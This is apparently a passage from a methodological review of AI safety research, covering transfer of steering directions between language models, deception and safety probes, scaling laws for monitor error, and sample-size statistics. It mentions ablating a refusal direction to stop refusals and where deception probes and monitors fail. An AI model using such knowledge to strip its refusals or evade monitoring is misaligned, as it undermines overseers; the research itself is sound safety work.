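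Armstrong and colleagues therefore bootstrap over models, drawing 11 with replacement each time. Each pair is weighted by the number of times its source was drawn multiplied by the number of times its target was drawn. If Gemma-2-2B is drawn three times, Llama-3.1-70B twice and Qwen2.5-7B never, the pair from Gemma to Llama counts six times and every pair with Qwen2.5-7B is left out.

Resampling models leaves out about four of the 11 in a typical draw. Resampling pairs keeps nearly every model in every draw, so it can't show how the result would change with a different set of models. The intervals from resampling models are two to three times as wide. For the general map on ARC, resampling pairs gives an interval of 2% to 30%, which looks like weak but real transfer, while resampling models gives −23% to 46%, which is compatible with no transfer.

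### Resampling families

Nine of the 11 models come from three families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), and the other two, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, are each the only model from their family. Armstrong and colleagues did not resample the five families, which a claim about untested families arguably requires.

How much this would widen the intervals depends on how alike the members of a family are. Take refusal with the general map, which has ten targets from four families because Mistral-7B is excluded. Suppose differences between targets cause most of the variation. If targets from one family were no more alike than targets from different families, the interval would stay near 37% to 70%. If they were identical, the ten targets would be worth about

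$$\frac{10^2}{3^2+3^2+3^2+1^2}=3.6$$

independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 26% to 81%. The true answer is probably somewhere in between. A bootstrap of five families would also be crude, because it has only 126 possible resamples.

Giving some families more weight would hardly change the refusal result with task prompts, because every target averaged at least 97%. A narrow range across targets is better evidence here than a narrow interval, because readers can check it without choosing what to resample.

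### Targets whose own direction fails

Recovery is meaningless when the native tool has no effect, so Armstrong and colleagues exclude such targets. For refusal, they use Mistral-7B only as a source, because it refuses just 9% of harmful prompts before any intervention and its own direction makes it refuse just 20% of harmless ones. For ARC, they exclude Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, because the correctness direction raised accuracy by less than 5 points or lowered it.

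These exclusions are reasonable, but they narrow the claim. The results support the claim that a direction carried over from another model works about as well as a model's own direction, where the model's own direction works. That is weaker than claiming that a direction from one model will work in others. Many of the steering methods rebuilt in 36 models failed, and recovery would be undefined for every failure. Someone with a new model doesn't know whether its own direction would work, and finding out requires the labels that carrying over a direction was supposed to make unnecessary.

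The researchers also used the target's labels to choose the steering strength and, for one model, the layer. The refusal direction of Qwen2.5-72B had no effect halfway through the network but produced full refusal three quarters of the way through. They therefore moved the whole experiment for that target to the later layer, which a user without labels would not have known to do.

Ablation removes the direction to stop a model refusing harmful requests. After the main run, the researchers excluded Gemma-2-27B from the ablation results because removing its own direction made every response repetitive. Including it lowers recovery with task prompts from 82% to 75%, and they report both figures.

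### Small denominators

The recovery ratio can also mislead for targets that narrowly pass. On ARC, the native direction raises accuracy by 12 points in Mistral-7B and by 35 in Qwen2.5-72B. The test has 500 questions, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points. A change of that size in the carried direction's accuracy moves recovery by 17 points in Mistral-7B and by 6 in Qwen2.5-72B.

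Recovery percentages vary even more across targets when a transfer fails. If a direction reduced the target to random guessing, accuracy would be about 25%, which is a recovery of −267% in Mistral-7B and −94% in Qwen2.5-72B. A few targets with small native gains may therefore account for much of the general map's low ARC average. Refusal is less prone to this problem because the native effect is about 50 points or more in nearly every target. Even so, when the map included only 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, six of the eight weakest runs targeted Llama-3.2-1B, which has one of the smallest native effects.

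*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) limits a similar ratio to between 0 and 1. This stops one extreme value from dominating the average, but it also hides cases where the intervention did harm and biases the average. If true recovery were zero everywhere and the measurements had normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the clipped average would be 0.08.

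### When random directions work as well

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, had reported a much less encouraging result. Syed fine-tuned four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code, which made them put code into answers that didn't call for it. The direction was the average activation after fine-tuning minus the average before it, and subtracting this direction from a model's activations should reduce the unwanted code.

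Six of the 12 ordered pairs showed a substantial reduction, by 13 to 46 responses out of 115, which would have looked like successful transfer if the study had not used controls. But all six failed the control test, because at least one control direction of the same length had at least half the effect. Random directions also failed every time, while the models' own directions mostly passed.

The 12 pairs also illustrate how results can depend on a shared source or target model. Steering Gemma failed with directions from all three other models, and Llama's direction failed in all three other models. Counting the Llama-to-Gemma pair once, these failures make up five of the six pairs with no real effect.

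Syed's results for Llama suggest one reason why the controls had such large effects. Subtracting Llama's own direction reduced the number of responses with code by 51, and random directions of the same length changed it by at most 2. Subtracting the direction carried over from Qwen reduced it by 46, and a random direction of that length reduced it by at least 23. Llama was the target in both cases, so the most likely explanation for the difference between the controls is that the carried direction was longer. Syed doesn't rescale carried directions to a standard length, and subtracting a long enough vector in any direction may stop a model from writing code. An arbitrary direction is less likely to make a model refuse harmless requests.

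Armstrong and colleagues say Agarwal (2026) found that steering across architectures worked for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and got worse below that size. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that Agarwal's 71.0% win rate comes from choosing the best of one to four usable strengths for each pair. At a fixed strength, the same method's average effect was −0.004. Some of the apparent success could therefore come from selecting the best strength, as can happen when selecting the best layer or seed.

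In Armstrong and colleagues' data, model size made no difference to refusal once the map included task prompts. The two smallest targets recovered 97% and 102%. On ARC, every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86% or more, while the two smaller sources, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, ranged from −25% to 89% across targets. But the ARC directions from these two models failed even in the models themselves, and the inclusion rule excludes them as targets but not as sources. The apparent effect of size may therefore come from transferring directions that didn't work in their original models.

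*VERS* (2026) extends the range of model sizes, using a direction that shortens a model's output. The direction reduced token use by 30% to 35% when it was carried from a model with 1.7 billion parameters into models with 8, 30 and 235 billion. A random direction sent through the same maps made outputs slightly longer. However, all three results come from one source model.

### Coverage

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the coverage of the map's training prompts. A regression can estimate how the two models correspond only along directions in which the training activations vary. Along an axis with total variation $s$, a ridge map with penalty $\lambda$ keeps a share $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the signal. If $\lambda$ is 1, an axis with $s=9$ keeps 90%, and one with $s=0.1$ keeps 9%. Ordinary questions vary little in how harmful they are, so a map fitted to them shrinks part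 of the refusal direction.

Their coverage score is the length of the source direction after this shrinkage, divided by its original length. If a direction of length 1 has a component of 0.6 that the map preserves fully and one of 0.8 that it removes, the score is 0.6. They prove that a score close to 1 guarantees that the carried direction points nearly the same way as the native one, provided that the two models correspond linearly on the prompts involved and the correspondence does not itself strongly shrink that direction.

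| Map for refusal | Coverage score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems only | 0.46 | 2% |
| General | 0.88 | 54% |
| General, with harmful and harmless prompts from other datasets | 0.96 | 88% |
| General, with task prompts | 0.995 | 102% |

This is good evidence that training prompts matter, because the models and tools stay the same and only the map changes. The general prompts already include 600 ARC questions, but the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, a format the general map was not trained on.

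Coverage is much less useful for explaining why some pairs of models do better than others. Across 3,500 refusal runs (seven maps, five seeds and 100 pairs), the rank correlation between coverage and recovery is 0.67, but most of that correlation comes from differences between maps. Among pairs using the general map it is −0.05, so coverage would not help someone choose a source model for a new target.

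*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) is consistent with the coverage account but doesn't test it directly. Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps between three models on neutral text and used them to carry truthfulness and sentiment directions. The maps predicted neutral text better ($R^2$ of 0.48 to 0.70) than texts about the concepts (0.13 to 0.47). Carried steering directions had 44% to 93% of the native effect, while carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC. Probes kept more than steering in 11 of 12 comparisons. A sign test would give a p-value of 0.006, but Sadeghi and Becker point out that the comparisons share models and aren't independent. On a scale that doesn't compress scores near an AUROC of 1, probes led in only nine of the 12.

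Poor coverage could explain why Syed's carried directions were no better than random ones. Syed fitted each map to activations from only 115 prompts, apparently recorded before the fine-tuning, so the fitting data may not have included the activations that the direction points towards. Poor coverage doesn't explain why random directions suppressed so much code, since they did almost nothing in Armstrong and colleagues' experiments. The explanation is still a hypothesis because nobody has refitted Syed's maps with activations from the fine-tuned models and compared carried and random directions at equal length. Armstrong and colleagues did not rerun Agarwal's experiments either.

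### A deception probe and the length of the prompt

A probe carried from one model to another can also succeed by detecting the wrong thing in both. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes to tell whether a model was lying on instruction, using Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Nyoma described each activation by its cosine similarity to the same model's activations for 48 neutral prompts, rather than fitting a map between models. Each activation becomes a list of 48 numbers that can be compared across models, so a probe trained on one model can be used on another.

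Across the six ordered pairs of models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.933. Each was significant at $p<0.001$ when Nyoma shuffled the labels. But the prompts that told a model to lie were longer than the honest ones, and shuffling the labels can't show whether the probes detected lying or just prompt length.

Nyoma then padded the honest prompts with neutral filler until the lengths matched. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained high, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer in the pairs with Phi-3 failed or reversed, and the AUROC from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. If padding had only removed length as a clue, the AUROC should have dropped towards 0.5. A score near 0 means that the probe still separated the two groups almost perfectly but ranked the padded honest prompts as the lies, so it was probably responding to the filler. Nyoma found that Phi-3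 is unusually sensitive to the filler and left the Phi-3 results unresolved.

Four of the six pairs include Phi-3, so the only length-controlled evidence comes from the other two models, tested in both directions. The abstract still reports the mean of 0.933.

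## Scaling laws for safety probes, tested by prediction

A developer who releases a new model usually has to train new safety probes for it, and learns how well they work only after collecting the labels. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tried to forecast probe performance from the model's size and the number of labels. They trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and compared two designs. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one layer's activations at the final token. The other design, CC++, uses activations from every layer at every token and scores a text by its highest smoothed token score. They trained separate probes at ten label counts, from 32 to a million, with three probe seeds per combination.

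Public safety datasets were too easy for this purpose. On 14 of them, a classifier that saw only which words a text contained reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 1.00. Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. One pair in the truth dataset differs only in whether Bruce Darnell was in the United States Army (true) or the Marine Corps (false). The other five datasets cover sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in data that an AI agent reads).

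With 36,000 test examples per dataset, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.0017 at an AUROC of 0.90. That is slightly optimistic, because the prompt-injection test consists of 1,800 pairs that each appear in ten different settings. Counting only the pairs raises the standard error to 0.005, which is still small compared with most differences between models.

### Why the error goes on a log scale

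Wu and Wei measure a probe by its error, $E=1-\text{AUROC}$, and plot it on a log scale. Raising AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the error, and so does raising it from 0.98 to 0.99, but the second step is a tenth as long on an ordinary AUROC axis. On a log scale of error, the two steps have the same length. A power law also becomes a straight line on log-log axes, which makes departures from it easy to see.

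The choice of scale changes the forecasts, so it can be tested by comparing them with measured errors. When fitted to the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, the power law came within 0.02 of the measured error in 68% of its predictions for the 32B and 72B models. A straight line fitted to the same three models on an ordinary error scale came that close in 14% of its predictions.

Operators of monitors can tolerate only a few false alarms, so AUROC doesn't quite measure what they care about. Wu and Wei also fitted their laws to the share of positive examples missed at a 1% false-positive rate. These fits were typically off by 0.02 to 0.06, somewhat worse than the 0.015 to 0.036 for the ordinary probe error.

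### The size law

With a million labels, the errors of CC++ on the truth dataset follow

$$E(N)=A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. For the seven Qwen2.5 models, $A$ is 0.15 and $\alpha$ is 0.22, with a standard error of 0.02. $A$ is the predicted error at one billion parameters, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the error falls.

The 7B model has 7.6 billion parameters, so its predicted error is $0.15\times7.6^{-0.22}=0.096$. For the 72B model, with 72.7 billion parameters, the predicted error is 0.058 and the measured error was 0.056. The 7B model did slightly worse than predicted, even though it was one of the models used to fit the law. Its error stayed above 0.10 even with a million labels, so a team that needed an error of 0.10 and trusted the law would have picked a model that couldn't reach it.

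Estimating the standard error of $\alpha$ from the scatter of the seven models around the line gives a 90% interval of about 0.18 to 0.26. Wu and Wei's published interval, 0.205 to 0.225, is a quarter as wide because they resampled only the three probe seeds and kept the same seven networks.

### The label law

A probe with no labels has an error of 0.5. As labels accumulate, the error falls towards the floor that the size law predicts:

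$$E(N,D)=E(N)+\bigl(0.5-E(N)\bigr)\frac{B}{B+D\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of labels, and the fraction is the remaining share of the gap between chance error and the error floor. For Qwen2.5, $B$ is 3,400. Halving the gap should take $3{,}400/\sqrt{7.6}$, or about 1,230 labels, for the 7B model and about 400 for the 72B model. With 10,000 labels, 11% of the gap remains for the 7B model, which gives a predicted error of 0.14. Quadrupling the model's size reduces the remaining share as much as doubling the number of labels.

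This law is rougher than the size law. When Wu and Wei fitted the halfway point separately for each model, it was 2,132 labels for the 7B model and 975 for the 3B model, so larger models did not always learn from fewer labels. Across the 70 measurements on Qwen2.5, the formula was typically off by 0.030 and at worst by 0.115. The square root is partly a convenience. When fitted separately for each family, the exponent on $N$ ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 across the five families, although a single shared exponent was 0.47. The last-token probe needs another constant because its error falls more gradually.

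### One formula, five sets of constants

The table gives the constants for CC++ on the truth dataset. The size range is the largest model's size divided by the smallest's.

| Family | Models | Size range | $A$ | $\alpha$ | Error multiplied by, per doubling of size | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.147 | 0.216 | 0.86 | 3,427 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.133 | 0.405 | 0.76 | 404 |
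| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.145 | 0.335 | 0.79 | 1,252 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.107 | 0.104 | 0.93 | 1,449 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.152 | 0.174 | 0.89 | 2,848 |

If the fitted slopes held for larger models, halving the error would take a model 5.5 times as large in Qwen3.5, 25 times as large in Qwen2.5 and nearly 800 times as large in Ministral-3. The constants don't transfer well even between generations from the same developer. For a 9-billion-parameter model, the Qwen2.5 constants give an error of about 0.09, while the Qwen3.5 line gives about 0.055. The laws can therefore forecast the error for a larger model in a family whose smaller models have already been probed, but they don't supply the constants for a new family. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* made a broader claim and treated family differences as minor.

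Treating the five values of $\alpha$ as draws from a population of families gives a 95% range of −0.12 to 0.62 for $\alpha$ in a sixth family. A negative value is unlikely, because the error fell with size in all five families and in two more that Wu and Wei tested with the last-token probe. But the range is too wide to be useful for planning.

Some of the spread in slopes may come from having so few model sizes. Wu and Wei refitted the law to every run of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models. Pairs gave an $\alpha$ from −0.08 to 0.57, runs of three gave 0.10 to 0.28, and runs of four gave 0.17 to 0.25. The slopes for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are within the range from Qwen2.5 runs spanning similar sizes, so they may not really differ from the Qwen2.5 slope. The slopes for Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 are steeper than those from any comparable Qwen2.5 run.

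*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) addresses the shortage of model sizes for ordinary benchmarks by replacing size with a few capability scores computed from standard tests. Families differed in how efficiently they turned training compute into these capabilities, but the capabilities predicted performance on harder tasks in the same way across families. Nobody seems to have tried this for probe error, where it might reduce the number of constants each new family needs.

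### A fit, a significance test and a forecast

The size law has two constants, and OLMo-3 has only two models to fit them to. A line passes exactly through any two points, so the fit would have been perfect whatever the errors were. The data could have contradicted only the direction of the slope. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) fits laws only to families with at least three models, which would exclude OLMo-3. Ministral-3 has three, so its fit could have failed, but there was little room for it to do so. The error predicted by its line falls by only about 0.012 from the smallest model to the largest, and the biggest miss is 0.006.

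Roberts and Pashler argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a close fit does not show how flexible a theory is, how firmly the data rule out other outcomes, or whether the theory could have fitted any plausible result. Seven Qwen2.5 models on one line are therefore much better evidence than two OLMo-3 models, even though the OLMo-3 fit is closer.

The Qwen2.5 slope is 11 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.0001 and is strong evidence that error falls with size in this family. But this significance test doesn't distinguish a power law from many other curves that would also pass it, including one that flattens out just above 72 billion parameters.

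A forecast gives a specific number, which can turn out to be too high or too low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls a result an accommodation if it was known when the theory was built, and a prediction if it had not yet been verified. Philosophers disagree about whether a result should carry extra weight just because it was predicted. For a fitted curve, prediction has the practical advantage that nobody can adjust the constants to match a measurement that doesn't exist yet.

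The prediction test is the strongest part of Wu and Wei's design. They fitted the laws on at least three of a family's smallest models, forecast the error at the next size, and say that they recorded each forecast before measuring. With the maximum number of labels, 72% of the forecasts were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. When the forecasts came instead from extending a straight line through the two largest fitted models, 54% were within 0.02.

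The paper describes no timestamp or public registration, however, so readers have to trust its account of the order of events. Wu and Wei also chose the form of the label law after seeing the curves of all seven Qwen2.5 models, four of which were later forecasting targets. They tried six functions and kept the best one with a single constant per model. That function also fitted best in nine of ten settings, so its success was probably not due to chance. Still, the Qwen2.5 forecasts are a stricter test of the constants than of the formula.

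Two other studies committed to a prediction or an analysis before the models that would test it were available. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law for models of particle-physics data and then trained five new models, using up to 113 times the compute of any model in the fit. The law predicted all five pretraining losses to within 1%. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) registered their analysis on 25 March 2026, before the release of the language model that would test it. Of seven prompts and settings that had produced a false result on the previous model, six did not do so on the new one. Probe forecasts could also be registered before each model release, so that the new model tests a recorded number instead of adding another chance of a false positive.

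### Seventy-two forecasts for six models

The 72% is 52 of 72 forecasts, but they cover only six models: four sizes of Qwen2.5, one Qwen3.5 and one Gemma-4. Each model has 12 forecasts, one for each combination of six datasets and two probe designs. There are no forecasts for OLMo-3 or Ministral-3 because they have too few sizes.

A margin of 0.02 is also generous when neighbouring models differ by less than that. On the Qwen2.5 truth line, moving from 32B to 72B lowers the error by 0.011, so a forecast of no change would fall within the margin. Wu and Wei therefore compared their law with a no-change forecast, using a relative margin of 25%. The law came within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for the no-change forecast. The difference of 24 points has a 95% interval of 8 to 39, computed by resampling combinations of probe, dataset and family because the individual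 forecasts are not independent.

Forecasting several sizes ahead is a harder test. The next table shows predictions for the four larger Qwen2.5 models based only on the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models, for 11 combinations of probe and dataset.

| Target model | Size law within 0.02 | No-change forecast within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 64% | 64% |
| 14B | 73% | 27% |
| 32B | 64% | 27% |
| 72B | 73% | 18% |

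The law did no better than assuming that nothing changes for the 7B model, but far better for the 72B model, which is about 24 times the size of the largest model in the fit. This is more convincing than the headline 72%, though it comes from a single model family.

The label law forecasts less well. Over whole learning curves, from 32 labels to a million, only 47% of 702 predictions were within 0.02. It still helped in choosing between more labels and a larger model, picking the cheaper option in 33 of 45 cases, compared with 26 for the best alternative rule. Wu and Wei also used the laws to choose between the two probe designs, and report a p-value of 0.005 for the advantage over a fixed rule. That test treats 92 random draws as independent, but they all come from the same six models.

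Forecasts far beyond 72 billion parameters would depend on the size law's assumption that error keeps falling towards zero, which the current data can't settle. When Wu and Wei fitted other formulas that allow a lower limit on error, they estimated it at 0.002 or less. But such limits are hard to estimate from small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that estimates of the lowest achievable loss varied greatly between samples, even though the fitted curves were similar near the data. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs. Curves that fitted the data at least as well as the standard fit gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

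### Beyond base models and purpose-built datasets

The six datasets come from three sources. Truth and sycophancy share the same facts, and harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections share the same requests. The policy violation dataset is the only one with its own source, and the size law fits it least closely on Qwen2.5, possibly because its labels are noisier. Registering a forecast in advance would not solve the problem of having so few sources. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) points out that a preregistered evaluation can still use an unrepresentative dataset.

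Evidence from ordinary benchmarks is mixed on how often smooth scaling carries over to other tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found predictable improvement in 18. Scores on one commonsense test scaled smoothly in one research group's setup but rose and fell in another's. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the training compute with an average error below 3 points. Neither study concerns probes, but they are a reason to test the size law with smaller models on a new dataset before relying on it there.

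A larger problem is that the laws describe base models, while monitors usually read models with further training. Wu and Wei tested the last-token probe on the instruction-tuned versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models, using the truth dataset. The law fitted to the base models overestimated the error in all 56 combinations of model and label count, by 0.084 on average. Tuning changed $\alpha$ only from 0.27 to 0.30, but it lowered $B$ from 281 to 16, so a tuned model needs about an eighteenth as many labels to cover half the distance to its floor. After the law was refitted to the smaller tuned models, all four forecasts of the next size at the highest label count were within 0.02. The procedure worked on tuned models, but the constants fitted to base models did not carry over to them.

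For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, it is unclear whether $N$ should be the total or the active parameter count. One such Qwen3.5 model has 35 billion parameters, with 3 billion active at a time. The family's line predicts an error of 0.028 from the total count and 0.089 from the active count, and the measured error was 0.044. The forecast from the total count would be a success by the 0.02 standard, although it is 36% too low.

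## How many models a general claim needs

Wu and Wei's sample of 20 models from five families is unusual. Only one of the five earlier probe studies they compare with their own covered more than one family. The number of models needed depends on the claim. "Most models have this property", "the average score is 0.73" and "method A beats method B" each need a different calculation. Some useful claims need only one model.

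### Most models show it

Suppose a finding holds in all 12 models tested. If a share $p$ of all models have the property, 12 independent models will all have it with probability $p^{12}$. The lower end of the 95% interval is the share at which this probability drops to 2.5%:

$$p=0.025^{1/12}\approx0.74$$

Twelve successes out of 12 therefore give a lower limit of about 74% for the true share, which supports "most". But if the 12 models come from four families, and models from the same family always agree, there are only four independent observations. The lower limit then falls to $0.025^{1/4}$, or about 40%, which is too low to support "most".

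The results for the correctness direction that Armstrong and colleagues built have the same problem. On TruthfulQA, the direction raised accuracy by at least 5 points in all 11 models, so the true share of models with such a gain is above 72% if the models are independent, and above 48% if each of the five families counts as one observation. On ARC, it did so in nine of the 11 models, which gives an interval of 48% to 98%.

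A claim about "nearly all models" needs far more evidence. Showing with 95% confidence (one-sided) that at least 95% of models have a property takes 59 models if all of them have it, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. If one model lacks the property, it takes 93 models in total. The largest steering study described above tested 36 models, and even success in all 36 would only show, at the same confidence, that the share is above 92%.

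A method can easily work in the first few models tested even if it fails in some others. For example, a method that works in 80% of models will work in all of the first three about half the time.

### The average effect

For an average, the calculation has to separate the sources of variation. Hermann, Hu and Mozer, in *Experimental Design and Analysis for AI Researchers*, call a factor random when its tested values stand for a larger set. A claim about untested models treats the models this way, and preferably their families too. The simplest hierarchical model that does so is

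$$\text{result}=\text{mean}+\text{family effect}+\text{model effect}+\text{item noise}$$

With $F$ families of equal size, $M$ models in total and $n$ test items per model, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{\tau_f^2}{F}+\frac{\tau_m^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2}{Mn}$$

Here $\tau_f$ is the standard deviation between families, $\tau_m$ is the standard deviation between models of one family, and $\sigma$ is the noise from a single item. Adding items shrinks only the term containing $\sigma$.

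The 11 AUROCs for evaluation awareness that Manek measured, to test the power law in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, can serve as an example. Ignoring family for now, their mean is 0.73 and their standard deviation is 0.076. The standard error of the mean is $0.076/\sqrt{11}$, or 0.023. For 11 models, the 95% interval extends 2.23 standard errors either way, from 0.68 to 0.78. (The multiplier grows quickly in small samples. Hermann and colleagues give 2.26 for ten observations and 4.30 for three.)

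Someone with a twelfth model wants to know that model's score, and the average is a poor guide to it. The prediction interval for one new model is

$$0.73\pm2.23\times0.076\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{11}}$$

or about 0.55 to 0.91. It covers everything from a probe that is barely better than guessing to a very good one. Testing more models would hardly narrow it. With an unlimited number and the same spread, it would still run from 0.58 to 0.88, because models really do differ.

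This interval assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, but a cruder calculation avoids that assumption. If 12 models are independent draws from one population, the last model's score falls between the lowest and highest scores of the other 11 with probability 10/12, or 83%. So the observed range, 0.586 to 0.873, is an 83% prediction interval. A study would need 39 models for its range to be a 95% prediction interval.

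Adding more test items helps even less. With 200 prompts of each kind, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.025 for an AUROC of 0.73, which accounts for about a tenth of the variance between the 11 scores. Removing this error entirely would reduce the standard deviation of the scores from 0.076 to 0.072 and narrow the interval for the mean from 0.679–0.782 to 0.682–0.779. Doubling the number of models to 22 instead would narrow the interval to 0.697–0.764.

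However, all 11 models were tested on the same 400 prompts. If those prompts happen to be easy, most of the scores rise together, and adding models can't average this out. How much this matters depends on how similar the models' errors are. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.53 between the errors of vision-language models from different families. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of 15 models on numerical estimates had correlations of about 0.65 by the more robust measures.

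Both studies looked at answers rather than probe scores, but if the errors in the AUROCs have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the mean is 0.029 instead of 0.023. Using 1,600 prompts instead of 400 would reduce it to about 0.024. Adding prompts beyond a few thousand would barely reduce it further.

### One method beats another

To compare two methods, researchers should run both on the same models and analyse the difference between their scores on each model. Hermann and colleagues show how much pairing can matter, using ten invented accuracies, five for each method. A test that treats them as two separate samples gives a p-value of 0.53, while a paired test gives 0.003 because the same method is ahead by 5 to 15 points in every pair.

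The number of models needed for a paired comparison is roughly

$$M\approx\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

where $d$ is the smallest average lead worth detecting and $s$ is the standard deviation of the lead across models. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a lead of that size.

Da Silva and colleagues tested the steering method DoLa in ten models, and the change in TruthfulQA accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.0 points. With that spread, detecting an average gain of 2 points takes about 18 models, or 20 after allowing for the small sample, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 70. With ten models, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of about 3 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

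The weak point of this calculation is $s$. Hermann and colleagues suggest estimating it from a pilot, but with a pilot of five models, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The required number of models depends on the square of the standard deviation, so a study planned with 18 models could need as few as 6 or as many as 150. It's safer to take $s$ from several published studies of similar methods. It's also safer to fix the number of models in advance because, as Hermann and colleagues warn, adding models until the result becomes significant raises the false-positive rate.

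Correlations across models need even larger samples. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of −0.16 across six models and rightly called it inconclusive, since detecting a correlation of 0.50 with 80% power takes about 29 models. The paper recommends at least 15 to 20 models for future work, but 15 to 20 would give only a 48% to 62% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.50.

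Repeated measurements can make a small sample look larger than it is in a hierarchical model too. In *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*, Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025) asked whether language models detect sexist posts better in English than in Spanish. They tested three multilingual models under six conditions in each language. Their hierarchical model gave a p-value of 0.011 with 22 degrees of freedom, which is high for a sample of three language models.

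This is because Benito-Santos and colleagues let each model have its own overall level but assumed that the gap between languages was the same in all of them. Under that assumption, 12 measurements on one model count as almost 12 pieces of evidence about the gap. They also ran a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares the gap with how much it varies between models. It has two degrees of freedom, and its p-value was 0.045. This second analysis is the relevant one for a claim about untested models. A hierarchical model can serve the same purpose if it lets the effect vary from model to model.

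### Twelve models from four families

These sample sizes all assume independent models. Related models count for less, and survey statisticians measure by how much with the design effect. For families of $m$ models each, it is

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two models from the same family. Dividing the number of models by the design effect gives the effective number. Twelve models from four families, with a correlation of 0.5, have a design effect of 2 and are worth about six independent models. Twelve successes in them would put the true share above roughly 54%, between the two answers calculated earlier.

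| Sample | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.2$ | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 families, 1 model each | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 families, 3 models each | 12 | 8.6 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 families, 6 models each | 12 | 6 | 3.4 | 2 |
| 4 families, 25 models each | 100 | 17.2 | 7.7 | 4 |

If results for models in the same family have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, a hundred models from four families provide less evidence than 12 models from 12 families. Four families can never provide more evidence than $4/\rho$ independent models, however many models a researcher adds from those families.

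The correlation can be close to 1 for near-duplicates. For each of the five Qwen3 networks that Nayan and colleagues entered twice, the two AUROCs for recognizing test transcripts differed by less than 0.015. On that measure, the ten entries provide about as much evidence as five.

The correlation is hard to estimate for ordinary families. Manek's three families have mean AUROCs of 0.745 (Qwen), 0.667 (Gemma) and 0.784 (Llama). A standard analysis of variance gives a correlation of about 0.2, but its 95% interval runs from 0 to above 0.9 because three families are too few to measure how much families differ. Treating the three family means as the only observations widens the interval for the overall mean from 0.68–0.78 to 0.58–0.88. Readers who don't trust the 0.2 estimate can treat the narrower interval as optimistic and the wider one as cautious.

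Linguists face the same difficulty, known as Galton's problem, when they look for universals of human language. Related languages inherit features from a common ancestor, and neighbouring ones borrow them. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, discusses a reported link between a language's number of speakers and its number of distinct sounds. The correlation looks very strong worldwide, but it is weak within each large region and negative in some. Languages with few speakers and languages with few sounds are both concentrated in Oceania, Australia and the Americas, so much of the worldwide correlation comes from differences between regions.

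Like human languages, language models have ancestors and something like borrowing, since developers train on much of the same web text and sometimes on the outputs of each other's models. Jäger compares analyses that treat languages as independent with others that include their family relationships, and gets very different results. But one of Jäger's examples uses 422 languages, and four or five model families are too few to correct reliably for how models are related.

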